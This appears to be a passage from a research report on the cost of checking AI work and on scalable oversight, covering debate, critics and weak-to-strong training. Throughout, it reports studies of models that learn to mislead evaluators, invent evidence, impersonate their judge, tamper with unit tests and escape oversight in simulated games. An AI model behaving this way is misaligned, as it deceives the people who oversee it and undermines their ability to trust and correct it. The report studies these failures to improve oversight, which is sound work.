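Then 35 experienced readers and 10 student programmers judged work from before and after training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

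| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong work accepted before | Wrong work accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of work that was actually right barely changed. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs than on the earlier ones, so they had not become careless. The trained models made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were more tangled, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed.

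Two years later, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found serious problems in the original study's set-up. The software had cut the stories so short that in 86–88% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer, and the reward model never saw the story. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, used a newer model and had it reason before answering, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, with no sign of reward hacking. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. They don't dispute that rewarding approval gives models an incentive to mislead.

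In a reply printed with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, Wen and colleagues say that many companies also shorten long inputs and that busy reviewers can't read long sources either. This is a reasonable defence of the reward model's limits, but it narrows their finding to what can happen when a model can't find the right answer and its judge can't see the evidence. Their numbers are a poor guide to how often ordinary training from human feedback has this effect.

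### What newer experiments add

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) avoided both problems. The researchers trained a model on mathematics problems that it could learn to solve. The judge was a weaker model that could read each problem and solution in full. The researchers knew the right answers but kept them out of training.

Accuracy peaked at about 73%, compared with 77% for a model trained on the right answers. It then fell while the judge's scores kept rising. Before training was a third complete, about 90% of solutions contained text impersonating the judge or another participant. The judge's assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With an even weaker judge, the decline began sooner. Adding a critic to argue against each solution slowed the decline considerably. A person would be unlikely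 to fall for a solution that announces its own verdict, so this trick matters less than the overall pattern, in which the model first got better at mathematics and then learned to fool the judge.

A stricter judge doesn't necessarily make a model more truthful. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Boyi Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a small model played the prosecutor in historical London trials. It was given a fixed list of evidence and was rewarded for how far it moved an AI juror towards conviction. With a juror who began with a 10% belief in guilt, training raised the number of invented claims from about one per trial to more than six. By the end of training, nearly every trial with this juror contained some false information, compared with 73% of trials with a neutral juror.

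When the researchers asked the model whether its invented claims matched the evidence, it often said they did, and it became worse at recognising the same inventions as training went on. Some of these inventions were therefore not lies in the usual sense, and an overseer can't rely on the worker's answer even when it is sincere. Penalising misconduct and giving guidance on acceptable tactics reduced the problem, but invented claims are easy to penalise only when there is a complete list of the evidence.

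People have trouble with persuasive models too. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed reasoning questions with an AI adviser. Some advisers argued for the right answer in each of the first four conversations, and others argued for the wrong one. Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation later followed the helpful adviser 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, participants followed the helpful adviser 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%, so they had learned nothing useful from the advisers' records. The researchers had instructed the advisers to argue for wrong answers, so the experiment measures how well people detect bad advice, not how often models give it.

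Leike and colleagues' remedy of asking for an explanation has also had a test. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati showed people AI answers to science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them to solve. Half of the answers were wrong. These acceptance rates follow from the paper's figures:

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
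|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Answer and the model's reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 75% | 58% |
| Answer and arguments on both sides | 68% | 47% |

An argument for the answer made people more willing to accept it whether or not it was right, though the effect was larger for right answers. Only arguments on both sides clearly moved people toward both accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. With 25 people in each group, many of these differences could be due to chance. An explanation like "83 × 97 = 8,051" works because readers can check it without relying on whoever wrote it. If they can't check an explanation, they have to trust the worker about that as well as the answer.

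### When a cheap check doesn't make oversight cheap

A check that is good enough for a buyer is also good enough for an overseer if it is as hard to fool on purpose as by accident. Lean's kernel comes close. Most everyday checks don't:

| Work | Buyer's check | What an overseer must also rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Lean proof of a vetted statement | run the kernel | almost nothing about its validity |
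| Program that sorts customer records | try it on today's records | harm on some other date or input |
| Summary of a long report | read the summary | an omission chosen to mislead |

The difference often doesn't matter. If a program makes small mistakes that its users soon notice, they can complain or stop using it, and the developer can learn from the complaints. Together, buyers' quick checks then provide fairly good oversight. They fail when a single error can do great harm, when its effects stay hidden for a long time, or when training has rewarded the worker for passing the check that the overseer relies on.

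The claim that the cost of checking explains automation, learning and oversight is weakest when the worker may mislead the checker. To a shop owner, the sorting program is among the easiest kinds of work to check, while a proof that would fill 250,000 pages is among the hardest to read. For an overseer who distrusts the author, the proof is easier to check than the program. Checkers accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within minutes, while a few successful runs of the sorting program establish very little.

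A defender of the claim could define the cost of checking as the cost of reliably judging a particular worker's output. That would make the claim more accurate, but the cost would then depend on who did the work, not just on the task. The same sorting program would take little effort to check if it came from a trusted colleague, but a lot if it came from a model trained to win reviewers' approval.

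## How far can AI assistance make oversight cheaper?

Using AI to look for flaws in AI work is one form of scalable oversight, a set of methods for helping people judge work they could not judge unaided. If these methods work, people's share of the checking could stay small as the amount of work grows. That would weaken the claim that people will lose the ability to supervise AI first in the areas where checking costs most.

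The best-known methods leave the person with different things to check:

| Method | What AI does | What the person still checks |
|---|---|---|
| Critiques | names suspected flaws | whether each flaw is real |
| Recursive reward modelling | reports on separate aspects of the work | whether the work is good, given the reports |
| Iterated amplification | answers smaller questions | how to split the question and combine the answers |
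| Debate | two systems argue until they disagree about something small | the last disputed point |

Critiques are the simplest form of AI assistance. If a critic names five suspected flaws in a report and each takes five minutes to confirm or dismiss, the reviewer spends 25 minutes, compared with 109 minutes for a full review in GDPval. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises earlier studies in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. Larger models were better critics, but their own work was also harder to criticise.

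Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling in 2018. A developer first trains models on tasks that people can judge, then uses those models to help people judge a harder task. To help judge a novel, for example, one model could summarise the plot while another looked for inconsistencies in the characters. A model trained on the resulting judgments can then help people judge an even harder task, so one model's mistakes may affect every later stage.

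In iterated amplification, a person splits a question into parts, copies of a model answer them, and the person combines the answers. A new model learns to give the combined answer directly, and copies of the new model help with the next round. If each question has five parts, then after three rounds an answer depends on 125 smaller ones, though the person never handles more than five at a time. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes this as automating and amplifying a baseline human judgement.

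*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue for different answers while a person decides which one wins. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A model trained to predict people's verdicts can judge most of the debates in their place.

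### A debate from start to finish

One of Irving and colleagues' examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims there are 82,026 primes below 1,048,576, when there are actually 82,025. To check this directly, a person would have to test about a million numbers. In a debate, Alice must give a separate count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong, and the other debater, Bob, identifies one that is. Alice then splits that half, and so on.

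| Times halved | Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1,048,575 | 82,026 | 82,025 |
| 1 | 0 to 524,287 | 43,391 | 43,390 |
| 13 | 0 to 127 | 32 | 31 |
| 14 | 64 to 127 | 14 | 13 |
| 15 | 64 to 95 | 7 | 6 |
| 16 | 80 to 95 | 3 | 2 |
| 17 | 88 to 95 | 2 | 1 |
| 18 | 88 to 91 | 2 | 1 |
| 19 | 90 to 91 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 | 91 | 1 | 0 |

The debaters now disagree only about whether 91 is prime. It equals 7 × 13, so Alice loses. The judge has checked 20 additions and one small number. Doubling the original range would add one more round.

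Debates about ordinary work would be less tidy. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, imagine one about a large change to a program. Bob says that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. Alice traces the function step by step, and Bob disputes one step, which calls a software library. Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob replies that the company runs a different version. The judge only has to look up the version number. But if Bob is wrong, the judge learns only that this objection fails, and can infer something about the whole change only if Bob chose the best objection available.

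### What a limited judge could settle

An AI system working alone can't easily convince a judge that no selection of the six numbers in the earlier example adds up to 102. In a debate, Bob can refute that claim by producing a selection that does. If Bob is capable and still can't produce one, the judge has good reason to accept the claim.

Each further exchange lets the judge settle harder questions. Irving and colleagues showed that if the number of exchanges can grow as a fixed power of the question's size, a judge who can do only quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE. This class contains the problems a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, however long the computation takes. It includes all of NP, as well as questions such as who wins a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves.

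The proof treats a debate as a game. Any PSPACE problem can be written as a question of the form "Is there a move for Alice such that, whatever Bob replies, there is another move for Alice...", where the judge can quickly check the final position. The full tree of possible games is enormous, but if both sides play perfectly, the result of one game gives the answer. Similarly, an amateur who couldn't find the best move in Go can still count the score at the end.

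The judge doesn't have to read much, either. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses one method in which Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to one faulty step. For a computation of s steps, the judge needs to read at most about log₂(s) + 3 bits. For a billion steps that is 33 bits, 30 to locate the step Bob points to and 3 to check it.

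These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who is always right about the last step. Irving and colleagues call the comparison with complexity theory an analogy, and they don't expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

### When neither side can find the flaw

In the prime-counting debate, Bob had to know the right counts. A real debater may know that an argument is wrong without being able to locate the error.

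Suppose Alice claims that 8,051 is prime because it has no factor from 2 to 25, from 26 to 50, from 51 to 75 or from 76 to 89. (A number that isn't prime always has a factor between 2 and its square root.) Bob can refute her by pointing to the last range and naming the factor 83. Now suppose Alice makes the same kind of claim about the product of two secret 300-digit primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. They know that one of Alice's ranges must contain a factor, but neither can tell which, so Bob has to guess and will almost certainly lose.

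Barnes described this "obfuscated arguments" problem in 2020, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say such arguments had arisen naturally in experiments. A dishonest debater can easily produce one, but answering it would take the honest debater an infeasible amount of work.

One response is to make Alice write out her whole argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates in which the debaters must supply a complete argument whose every step a person could check. Alice can't do this for the 600-digit number, because she would have to list every division. The honest debater needs only a feasible amount of computing, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the work is, so a person might read only a few sentences of a long contract. Brown-Cohen and colleagues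 also checked one of their main theorems in Lean.

The method works only where a complete argument exists and the models can write it. For a large program, Alice would need documentation with an answer to every plausible objection.

Prover–estimator debate, the method in *Avoiding Obfuscation*, lets Alice go on splitting claims but no longer makes Bob find the flaw. Bob estimates how likely each part is to be true. Alice must then pick a part and say whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and gains or loses according to how far it is from the truth. For the 600-digit number, Bob can say that exactly one of the four ranges contains a factor and that each has a 75% chance of being free of one. If Alice picks a range and says that 75% is too low, the average gain is

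0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0

Alice gains nothing from a flaw that neither side can locate, and Bob's estimates already imply that the number isn't prime.

However, Bob can also cast doubt on good arguments. An honest Alice is sure of winning only with a "stable" argument, one whose conclusion changes little when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. A chain of 100 necessary steps is not stable. If each step has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chain holds only 37% of the time. The method may reject such an argument even when it is correct.

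The guarantee against a dishonest Alice also holds only on average over many questions. The bound on Bob's computation grows more than eightfold with each extra part in a split, so Alice must split claims into a few parts at a time. Three of the paper's authors found an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) present a newer method in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 published papers support an assumption, and lists 66 that she says do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support the assumption, so at least 17 of the 66 don't belong on the list. If Bob checks one listed paper at random, he has about a one-in-four chance of catching a false entry. If Alice had listed only 50 papers, a single wrong one could overturn the claim, and Bob could win by objecting that the argument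 is too fragile.

When each paper's reliability depends on further claims, the chances of finding a false claim at each layer multiply. With three layers and a one-in-four chance at each, one attempt finds a false claim at the bottom 1 time in 64, so Bob needs about 293 attempts to be 99% sure of finding one. A full search would cover 970,299 claims if every claim had 99 parts. Honesty is the best strategy on every question, not just on average.

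Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do fundamentally better without further assumptions about how human judgement works. AI assistance can therefore greatly reduce the work of searching for a flaw, but that work still grows with the number of layers and with the fragility of the argument at each one.

### Debates with human judges

The theory assumes that people judge the final point correctly. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate helps non-experts judge claims about ten little-known scientific and technical developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers, each with three turns of up to 100 words. Participants chose between the two answers before and after reading the debate.

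The share of correct answers rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It did not improve when a single copy argued for one answer and the participant could ask questions (51.3% to 48.8%). The benefit therefore came from hearing an opponent and not merely from talking to a stronger model.

Still, random guessing would have been right 50% of the time. If judges wrongly accept 42% of bad answers and wrongly reject 42% of good ones, the earlier formula 1 − f − m gives a training signal about 15% as strong as one from a perfect check. A weighted vote did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but each verdict takes several people's time.

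Debaters can also sway judges through style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read one AI debate about a detective story and judged who the culprit was. In most of the debates, the researchers had one side use a manipulative style, such as needless jargon, extra length or faulty logic. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether that side was accusing the real culprit or an innocent suspect.

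The researchers kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so arbitrary jargon would probably have less effect. But training selects arguments in much the same way, by rewarding whatever sways the judge. In real training both debaters would learn these tricks, and the effects might partly cancel out.

### Debates with AI judges

Training needs far more verdicts than people can give, so most of the judges would have to be models. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate had mixed results with AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be due to chance.

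Kenton and colleagues' experiment, in which a model learned to fool a weaker judge, gives the best evidence on training. Adding a critic raised the peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the right answers. The critic therefore closed 45% of the gap:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

Slowing the decline after the peak was more useful, because when the correct answers aren't known, a developer can't tell when accuracy starts to fall and so doesn't know when to stop.

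The critic needed supervision as well. In early runs without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them anyway because it was rewarded for winning. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations. Letting the first model reply in a further round compensated for much of the judge's weakness. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict them.

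Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps a judge without any training. A strong model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model gave the verdict. In three of five model pairings, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. The critic made no difference in the other two pairings.

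In the pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested what the critic said. In the others, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less for itself once a critic had spoken. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, so a single critique may be enough when nobody is training the debaters.

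In these tests, the judge could see everything the debaters could. Some earlier successes, including one by Khan and colleagues in 2024, came from debates about a text that the judge couldn't see. Debaters can help such a judge by quoting the relevant evidence, but finding evidence is a different problem from judging evidence that is hard to understand.

### Overseeing a much stronger system

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how success changes as the system being overseen gets stronger than its overseer. They rated models on the Elo scale used in chess, on which a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games for every one lost. Models then played four games in which one side tried to escape or mislead the other's oversight. From the results, the researchers estimated the overseer's chance of success when it starts 400 points behind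 in general ability:

| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | pick the true side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | identify a secret enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | spot hidden behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate seems to do far better than the other games partly because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, while random play almost never succeeds in the others.

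The estimates already allow for help from intermediate systems. A trusted model can oversee a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so four steps that each work 90% of the time would all succeed only 66% of the time. Even with the best number of steps, success generally fell as the capability gap widened.

The games also differed in who gained from greater ability. In debate, better models made better judges, while the debaters' ability hardly mattered. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the attacker more than the overseer, mainly because stronger models more often wrote a working backdoor, though they were no better at hiding it. These are small simulations in which models misbehaved on instruction, so the percentages are a poor guide to real systems.

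### Relying on the stronger model

Weak-to-strong generalisation takes a different approach. Instead of helping the supervisor, the developer trains a strong model on a weaker supervisor's imperfect verdicts and hopes that it learns what the supervisor was trying to teach, without the mistakes. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the idea in 2023, using a weaker model in place of a human supervisor. They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

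PGR = (strong model trained on weak verdicts − weak supervisor) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, its student 75% and a student with correct answers 80%, the PGR is 15/20, or 75%. A PGR of zero means that the student is no better than its supervisor. (Kenton and colleagues' 45% is the same kind of measure, but starts from the model trained without a critic.)

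In weak-to-strong training, a student model can outdo its supervisor because it may have already learned the task in earlier training, and the supervisor's random mistakes have no consistent pattern for it to learn. But if the supervisor always accepts the same kind of flaw, the student may learn to accept it too. The method is therefore least dependable where human judgement is systematically wrong.

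It is also hard to confirm that it has worked. The formula requires correct answers, both to score the student and to train the model the student is compared with. AI agents have already begun working to raise the PGR on tasks with known answers, but researchers cannot compute it for work that nobody can judge. Bowkis and colleagues see two ways forward. Researchers could learn enough about how models generalise to predict the result, or they could use methods such as debate to check the student's work, though that would bring back the effort of checking.

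### Checking the assistance

When AI systems check other AI systems, they may all miss the same flaws. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a panel of three other language models reached the same wrong verdict in 82 of 83 cases where one judge model was confidently wrong. If the panel had been wrong 10% of the time, independently of the judge, it would have repeated only about eight of the errors. Some of the answers treated as correct may have been wrong, which would make the judges look worse than they were. Even so, adding more models to a panel may do little to improve its verdicts.

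Splitting up a task doesn't always produce parts as simple to check as a version number. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. Experts may disagree about that even after hearing the best arguments on both sides. Splitting the task still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but how often this is true for research is an open question. Someone also has to combine the answers, which is difficult when the same mistake could affect several of them.

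The critic also needs checking, which takes more time. In the earlier example, a reviewer spent 25 minutes on a critic's five suspected flaws. If the reviewer also does a full 109-minute review of one report in twenty, the average rises to about 30 minutes per report, still less than a third of the time needed to review every report in full. But those full reviews can reveal only the flaws that a person can find without help.

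An overseer could instead plant flaws in good work and count how many the critic finds. The critic would have to find about 300 planted flaws without missing any for the overseer to be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in a hundred. The overseer can run this test once for many reviews, at least until the model doing the work changes. However, the test covers only flaws that somebody has already thought of, and a model trained against the critic is likely to be left with other kinds.

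## What happens when machines produce more than people can check?

A reviewer who spends 30 minutes on each report, as in the last example, can check about 80 a week. If AI writes a thousand reports a week, checking them all takes 12 or 13 people, and ten thousand would take 125. Each check takes less time with AI assistance, but the total work still grows with AI's output unless people check a smaller share of it.

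Catalini, Hui and Wu center their model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* on this problem. According to Clark's (2026) summary in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 447*, they conclude that whether people control and benefit from an economy run largely by machines will depend on how much of their ability they put into monitoring and verification.

### Two costs and four zones

The model gives each task two costs:

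cost to automate = task entropy / (compute × knowledge)

cost to verify = wage × feedback delay / experience

The cost to verify is the formula w(S) × t / S from the start of the report. In the cost to automate, entropy stands for how many hard-to-measure things a good result depends on, and knowledge includes published research and a firm's private records. If a task has an entropy of 1,200, compute is 10 and knowledge is 6, automating it costs 1,200 / (10 × 6) = 20. Doubling the compute halves the cost to 10. Catalini, Hui and Wu expect the cost to automate to fall much faster than the cost to verify, because compute can grow very quickly while people gain experience slowly.

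A firm automates a task when that costs less than paying a person. It can afford to check the result when the cost to verify is below its verification budget, the most it is willing to spend on checking. These two conditions divide work into four zones. The figures below are invented, with a wage of 100 and a budget of 50:

| Task | Cost to automate | Cost to verify | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort a shop's customer records, with tests | 1 | 2 | Safe industrial |
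| Write the shop's ten-year plan | 5 | 5,000 | Runaway risk |
| Clean a hotel room | 400 | 3 | Human artisan |
| Bring up a foster child | 50,000 | 20,000 | Pure tacit |

Ten-year plans are the worrying case, because a language model can write one in a minute and nobody will know for years whether it was good.

The two formulas have no terms in common, so under them a task can be as cheap to automate as simple arithmetic even if its results take ten years to arrive. That conflicts with verifier's law, since a model can't practise a task when feedback takes that long. The formulas make most sense for work that AI can imitate without learning from outcomes, such as writing a plan that sounds plausible.

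The measurability gap is the share of tasks that machines can do affordably minus the share that people can verify affordably. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 40 are in the safe industrial zone, 25 in runaway risk, 20 in human artisan and 15 in pure tacit. Machines can affordably do the 65 safe industrial and runaway risk tasks, and people can affordably verify the 60 safe industrial and human artisan tasks. The gap is only 5 percentage points, even though machines can do 25 tasks that nobody can afford to check. This is because the calculation subtracts the 20 human artisan tasks from those 25.

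Catalini, Hui and Wu acknowledge that the danger comes from the runaway risk zone, but they use the gap to determine how fast AI drifts from human intentions. The size of the zone is a better warning sign, because the gap can also widen when machines learn tasks that are easy to check. If robots learn to clean hotel rooms and do nine other artisan tasks, all easy to check, the gap triples to 15 points and the pressure on alignment triples too.

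### Why unchecked work can pay

A firm has less reason to check its work if other people bear most of the cost of its errors. The model adds up the result across the economy:

undetected bad work = (1 − alignment) × (1 − verified share) × amount of machine work

Alignment here is a number between 0 and 1, which can be read as the share of machine work that does what people wanted. If machines produce 1,000 pieces of work with an alignment of 0.95 and people check 600 of them (60%), 20 bad pieces go undetected. If output doubles but people still check only 600 pieces, the share checked falls to 30% and 70 bad pieces go undetected.

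Competition makes firms even less willing to check. A firm that checks carefully produces tools and lessons that its rivals can use for free, and customers won't pay more for checked work if they can't tell it from unchecked work.

Catalini, Hui and Wu call the possible result a "Hollow Economy", in which measured output soars while less and less of it is useful. In their model, each additional AI worker destroys more than it adds if alignment is below a certain level. Suppose a verified unit of machine work adds a tenth as much as a misaligned, unverified unit destroys. An additional AI worker then adds more than it destroys if alignment is above 0.6 when 80% of work is verified, or above 0.975 when only 20% is.

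### Where future checkers come from

People learn to judge work mostly by doing it. In the simplest version of the model, experience settles at

experience = (time spent on work + time spent on practice) / rate of forgetting

If people spend half their time on such work and forget 10% of what they know each year, their experience settles at 5. If machines take over four-fifths of the work, experience eventually falls to 1, and each check costs five times as much if wages stay the same. The decline is slow enough to overlook. After ten years, experience is still about 2.5 and the cost of checking has doubled. Catalini, Hui and Wu call this the "Missing Junior Loop", because firms mostly automate the tasks that beginners used to learn from.

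Experts also train their own replacements, which they call the "Codifier's Curse". A lawyer who corrects machine-drafted contracts all day produces thousands of examples that a developer can use to train a better drafting system. Refusing the job would achieve little, because another lawyer would take it. Similarly, DeepSeek used mathematicians' scores to train a verifier for DeepSeekMath-V2, and the verifier later took over the scoring. This gave the developer a cheap checker, so the curse threatens experts' pay more clearly than it threatens the supply of checking. It threatens oversight only if the trained checker misses faults that the experts would have caught.

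The model is also inconsistent about how losing experience affects the cost of checking. Its main version holds wages fixed, so less experienced checkers make checking more expensive. But under the "verification cost disease" mentioned earlier, wages rise faster than experience, so less experienced checkers would make checking cheaper. They would presumably also miss more errors, which the formula leaves out.

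Some evidence suggests that beginners are losing work. Catalini, Hui and Wu cite research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones. The losses were concentrated where AI mostly does the work instead of helping a person do it. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) reports that employment of older workers in the same occupations stayed level or grew. However, the fall began in late 2022, when interest rates were also rising sharply, and employers may have cut junior hiring in exposed occupations partly for that reason. It will take years to see whether fewer junior jobs lead to fewer capable senior people.

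Afrouzi and colleagues also cite a more direct test of the learning mechanism, an experiment in which Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned some people to use AI. Those who used it gained less skill. People may also learn less from their colleagues. In another experiment that Catalini, Hui and Wu describe, people working with AI sent 18% fewer social and emotional messages than people working with other people.

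Afrouzi and colleagues propose a theory in which losing junior work is avoidable. Everyone in their model starts as a worker, learns from tasks that haven't been automated, and becomes a manager after gaining enough skill. Managers use skill and technology together to create new tasks. Cheaper AI therefore removes some of the tasks that beginners learn from, but it also helps managers create others.

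When on-the-job learning matters enough, the same economy can settle into either of two states. In one, firms automate little, beginners learn a lot, and skilled managers keep creating work for the next generation. Cheaper AI makes this economy richer. In the other, firms automate most junior work and people learn little. Cheaper AI then pushes learning towards zero, which Afrouzi and colleagues call a "human-capital trap".

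Profits and wages would give little warning of the trap. Firms earn about the same profits in both states, so they have no reason to prefer the better one. Workers' wages are higher in the low-learning state, although their lifetime welfare is lower. No single firm can fix this, because its hiring barely affects how much people learn across the economy and its trained workers can leave for a competitor.

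Afrouzi and colleagues conclude that a tax on all AI could backfire because it would also discourage managers from creating new tasks. They recommend taxing the profits from automating existing tasks and subsidising the creation of new ones at the same rate. Their results come from mathematics and numerical examples, so they can't show which state a real economy is in. The researchers also measure skill by what it produces, but a manager who is good at inventing new tasks may still be bad at spotting an AI system's mistakes.

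### Is verification the bottleneck by definition?

Nobody has fitted Catalini, Hui and Wu's model to data. Its curves are illustrations, and its main result follows quickly from its assumptions. In the simplified version, the share of tasks that machines can do affordably equals the wage times compute, up to a maximum of 100%. If that share is 40% today, doubling compute makes it 80%, and another doubling takes it to 100%. The share that people can verify doesn't grow with compute, so the machines' share will eventually exceed it if compute keeps growing. We don't yet know whether verification improves as slowly in practice as it does in the model.

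The model's definitions make this harder to answer. A check that becomes measurable, such as a unit test, stops counting as verification and becomes execution, the part that machines do. Mathematicians who read proofs line by line were therefore verifying, but a computer running Lean is executing. Verification remains the bottleneck however much checking machines take over, because it includes only what they can't yet check. Data could contradict a claim about quantities, such as that people spend a growing share of their time checking, or that a growing share of machine work reaches customers unread.

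AI checkers are the most obvious way to close the gap, but the model's assumptions largely rule them out. In the model, their cost falls towards zero as compute grows, but it also multiplies the rate of drift by a "correlation penalty", assumed to be far greater than 1, on the grounds that a checker similar to the worker will miss the same errors.

The experiments described earlier support the concern, but they do not show that the penalty is always so large. A panel of three language models repeated nearly all of another judge's confident mistakes, while a critic that argued against each solution made a weak judge more accurate. Catalini, Hui and Wu themselves mention a case in which one model read another's written reasoning and caught it tampering with unit tests.

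Monperrus takes the opposite view in an undated essay, writing "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker." Code review worked when authors and reviewers moved at a similar pace, but someone who must approve thousands of plausible lines a day will eventually approve them without reading them. Monperrus therefore wants AI to check whatever AI produces, including research papers.

The essay offers no data and doesn't consider sampling. To estimate average quality, a reviewer needs a random sample hardly larger for ten million pieces than for ten thousand, so someone with limited time can do this for almost unlimited output. But sampling can't catch every failure, which matters when a single one could be disastrous.

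An AI checker can be useful even if it isn't independent of the worker it checks, because the alternative is often no check at all. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pieces are faulty. A person who has time to read 50 pieces and recognises 80% of faults catches about four faulty pieces. An AI checker that reads everything but misses half the faults catches 50. The risk is that people then trust the remaining work too much, or use the time saved to produce far more of it. Catalini, Hui and Wu recommend checkers that are independent of the worker, but acknowledge near the end of their paper that the future may "inevitably" depend on AI to verify AI.

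### Signs of overload

Knuth's moratorium on error reports and the surge of submissions to STOC show reviewers falling behind. Open-source projects have had the same trouble. In January 2026, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer project curl, announced that it would stop paying for reports of security flaws after a flood of worthless ones, many written with AI. Volunteers had to read each report to find out that it was worthless, while the sender lost almost nothing by trying.

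Evidence from software companies is less direct. According to Catalini, Hui and Wu, Google's DORA reports found that software teams using more AI had less stable releases, even though people felt more productive. Unread code could cause that, but so could larger or more frequent releases. Catalini, Hui and Wu also cite Ethan Mollick's finding that some employees hide their use of AI, so their managers don't know which work needs closer checking.

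In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. Anyone with access to a legal database could have discovered this within minutes, so the mistake had little to do with the difficulty of checking. In Catalini, Hui and Wu's model, people make every check they have the resources to make. Here they skipped an easy one, apparently because the text looked right, and more time and better tools don't help people who see no reason to check.

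### Getting what you measure

In the economic model, people lose track of what machines are doing because checking costs too much. Seven years earlier, *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) described another way this could happen. It starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. For example, a campaign can find out by trial and error which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so it helps most with goals people can measure quickly.

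Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report 500 of them. More patrols would prevent 100 burglaries, which would reduce reports by 50. A more tedious reporting form would make one in five of the victims who now report give up, which would reduce reports by 100 without preventing any burglaries. An AI system that the city rewards for reducing reports will choose the form.

The city could discover this by surveying victims, then reward the system for better survey results too. Christiano expects such repairs to work for a while. But as society depends on more complex systems, people will no longer be able to tell which measures need repair. They will hand that job to AI too, and AI will again pursue something measurable. Profits, crime figures and reported satisfaction could all keep improving, so people may never all agree that something has gone wrong. In the talk *How Misalignment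 Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano imagines a world in which very few people understand the most important fields.

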